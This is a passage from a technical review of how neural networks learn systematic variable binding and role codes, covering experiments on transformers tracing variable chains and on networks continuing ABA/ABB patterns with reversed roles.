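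Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioral systematicity, which tests measure, from representational systematicity, which concerns the codes inside the network. They think Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representational systematicity. A network can behave systematically without systematic codes by using a shortcut, or it can have systematic codes and fail to use them. In one study they describe, a transformer had learned a task whose examples combined several hidden factors. A probe could recover the factors from the transformer's activations, but the transformer didn't use them on new combinations, and it failed.

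A test's format can also hide a network's abilities. In COGS, a benchmark that Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a network must translate English sentences into logical notation. Some test items directly test transfer across roles by using a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. When a later version removed irrelevant symbols from the notation and made other changes that preserved meaning, the same networks did much better on unfamiliar sentence structures. Vegner and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities are hard to infer from its COGS scores. They recommend controlling the training data and also examining the network's internals, as two studies of variables and roles have done.

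### Following variables through a program

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a letter either a digit or another letter, and line 17 asks for the value of one letter. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The chain can have up to four steps, and the program contains other chains as distractions. Here j is a filler in one line and is assigned a filler in another, much as Mary is loved in one fact and loves in the next.

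The network went through three phases:

1. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%.
2. Accuracy then rose to 56%, because the network had learned to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the one on the second. This often worked, since long chains tended to start early in the program.
3. Between steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose from 56% to more than 99.9%, whatever the length of the chain or the position of the answer.

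Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find the final mechanism, with a second program that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. In the example, the digit moves from the 2 in k = 2 to the k in j = k, then to the j in w = j, and finally to the w in the question and the colon after it. Each move happens in a later layer than the one before. One attention head took part in two of the moves, which suggests that the network reuses the same operation.

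The network also represented letters and digits separately. In the vectors at the right-hand side of each line, 10 dimensions carried the digit and 26 others carried the letter. Exchanging only the digit part with another program changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the letter part did so in 87%. Together the two codes took up 36 dimensions, whereas a network with a separate feature for each letter-digit pair would need 260 features.

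The network kept using the shortcut after it learned the systematic method. When the answer was on the first line, the digit still moved straight to the end of the program in an early layer, and pasting in a new digit there succeeded more than 80% of the time. The network appears to use the systematic method only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. The tracing also worked less well for four-step chains, where the signal disappeared after the second step, so the tracing doesn't fully explain how the network solves them.

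Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for why such methods appear late and suddenly. An attention head's learning signal for a token is proportional to the attention it already gives that token. If a common but superficial cue scores 5 points higher than the correct token, softmax leaves the correct token with less than 1% of the weight, and the head learns almost nothing about it. Once the head attends less to the cue, learning speeds up abruptly. In a small transformer they trained on simple code, the learning signal for variable names was weak at first and then surged.

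In Hadley's terms, the test programs contain new combinations but no letters in new roles. All 26 letters must have occurred many times on both sides of the equals sign in the 450,000 training programs. The study shows that a transformer can learn a general binding method, but it does not show that the method would work for a letter that appeared on only one side in training.

### Reversing the roles

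In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026), Melody Li and Taylor Webb tested this kind of restriction by training networks to continue patterns. Each input starts with an example of three arbitrary tokens that follows either the rule ABA, as in "dog cup dog", or ABB, as in "dog cup cup". The first two tokens of a new triple follow, such as "pen hat". The correct answer is "pen" under ABA and "hat" under ABB. A and B are roles, and the tokens are their fillers.

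In a trained transformer, three attention heads in an early layer attended from the example's third token to the earlier token that matched it. Their output depended on whether the match was with A or B, not on which tokens were involved. Later layers used this output to choose between the two new tokens.

To test whether a network relied on such a role code, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the example's third token over many ABA inputs and over matching ABB inputs. On new inputs, they subtracted one average and added the other at every layer, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with binding IDs. If the network uses a code for A and B that works for any token, it should then give the opposite rule's answer. The flip rate is the percentage of inputs on which it does.

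They then reserved some training tokens for role A and an equal number for role B, and reversed these roles in the test. When all tokens are reserved, a network can learn a shortcut that doesn't require comparing tokens. If "dog" is always an A, an example that ends in "dog" must follow ABA. The network only has to learn each token's role, and every role it learned is wrong in the test.

Accuracy on ordinary test inputs stayed near its maximum regardless of how many tokens were reserved, but the flip rate fell from 98% with no tokens reserved to almost zero with all of them reserved. Two networks with the same accuracy could therefore have solved the task in quite different ways.

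Other changes to the training data had effects of similar size:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Patterns, 50 different tokens | 0% |
| Patterns, 100 different tokens | 5% |
| Patterns, 500 or more different tokens | Close to 100% |
| Patterns, 100 tokens and ten rules instead of two | 95% |
| Pairs such as "Alice friendly, Bob tall", no reserved tokens | 100% |
| The same pairs, all tokens reserved | 44% |

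Li and Webb don't reconcile the 5% for 100 tokens with the 98% in the experiment on reserved tokens. The latter used vocabularies of 100 to 20,000 tokens and more training inputs, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

The role code could also develop long after a network had mastered the task. With 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first leveled off, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy leveled off. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the shortcut.

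Networks could sometimes handle reversed roles even when each token had filled only one role in training. With 100 tokens and two rules, a network trained this way failed, but with 10,000 tokens, networks handled the reversed roles perfectly. Within this simple task, the second result meets Hadley's requirement that a network handle familiar items in new positions.

### What the results say about architecture

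Li and Webb also removed parts of the transformer, one at a time, to find out which ones the role code needs. They used 10,000 tokens throughout. The flip rate was still 100% when each position had its own multilayer perceptron weights, and when queries, keys and values used the same matrix. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the usual way of comparing queries with keys. They also trained a plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives the vectors of all the tokens at once. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, but it took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer.

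The perceptron responded to the training data in the same way. Its flip rate fell as more tokens were reserved. It failed when the roles were reversed with 100 tokens and strong restrictions, but succeeded with 10,000 tokens. Li and Webb conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause of such codes.

This undercuts any claim that transformers can bind because they have attention. It also complicates Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that an architecture should guarantee systematicity, because whether the same architecture acquired a general role code depended on its training. A defender of networks would have to explain human systematicity partly by the variety of human experience.

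The plain perceptron succeeded even though it is a feedforward network, the type that Phillips had shown to fail. In Phillips's network, each word had a different unit for each position. In Li and Webb's perceptron, a token has the same learned vector in every position, and the network uses the same table of vectors to choose its answer. The design therefore gives Mary the same code in first and second place from the start. None of Li and Webb's variants removed this feature.

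Phillips's count of training examples suggests why a large vocabulary might then be enough. The perceptron's token vectors have 64 numbers each. If 5,000 tokens fill role A in training, they are more than enough to determine how the network should treat any vector in that role, including those of tokens that have only filled role B. Fifty tokens in each role are too few, because there are fewer tokens than dimensions. Li and Webb didn't test this explanation. One test would be to give the perceptron a separate table of vectors for each position, as in Phillips's network. If his analysis is right, the perceptron would then fail on reversed roles, however varied its training data.
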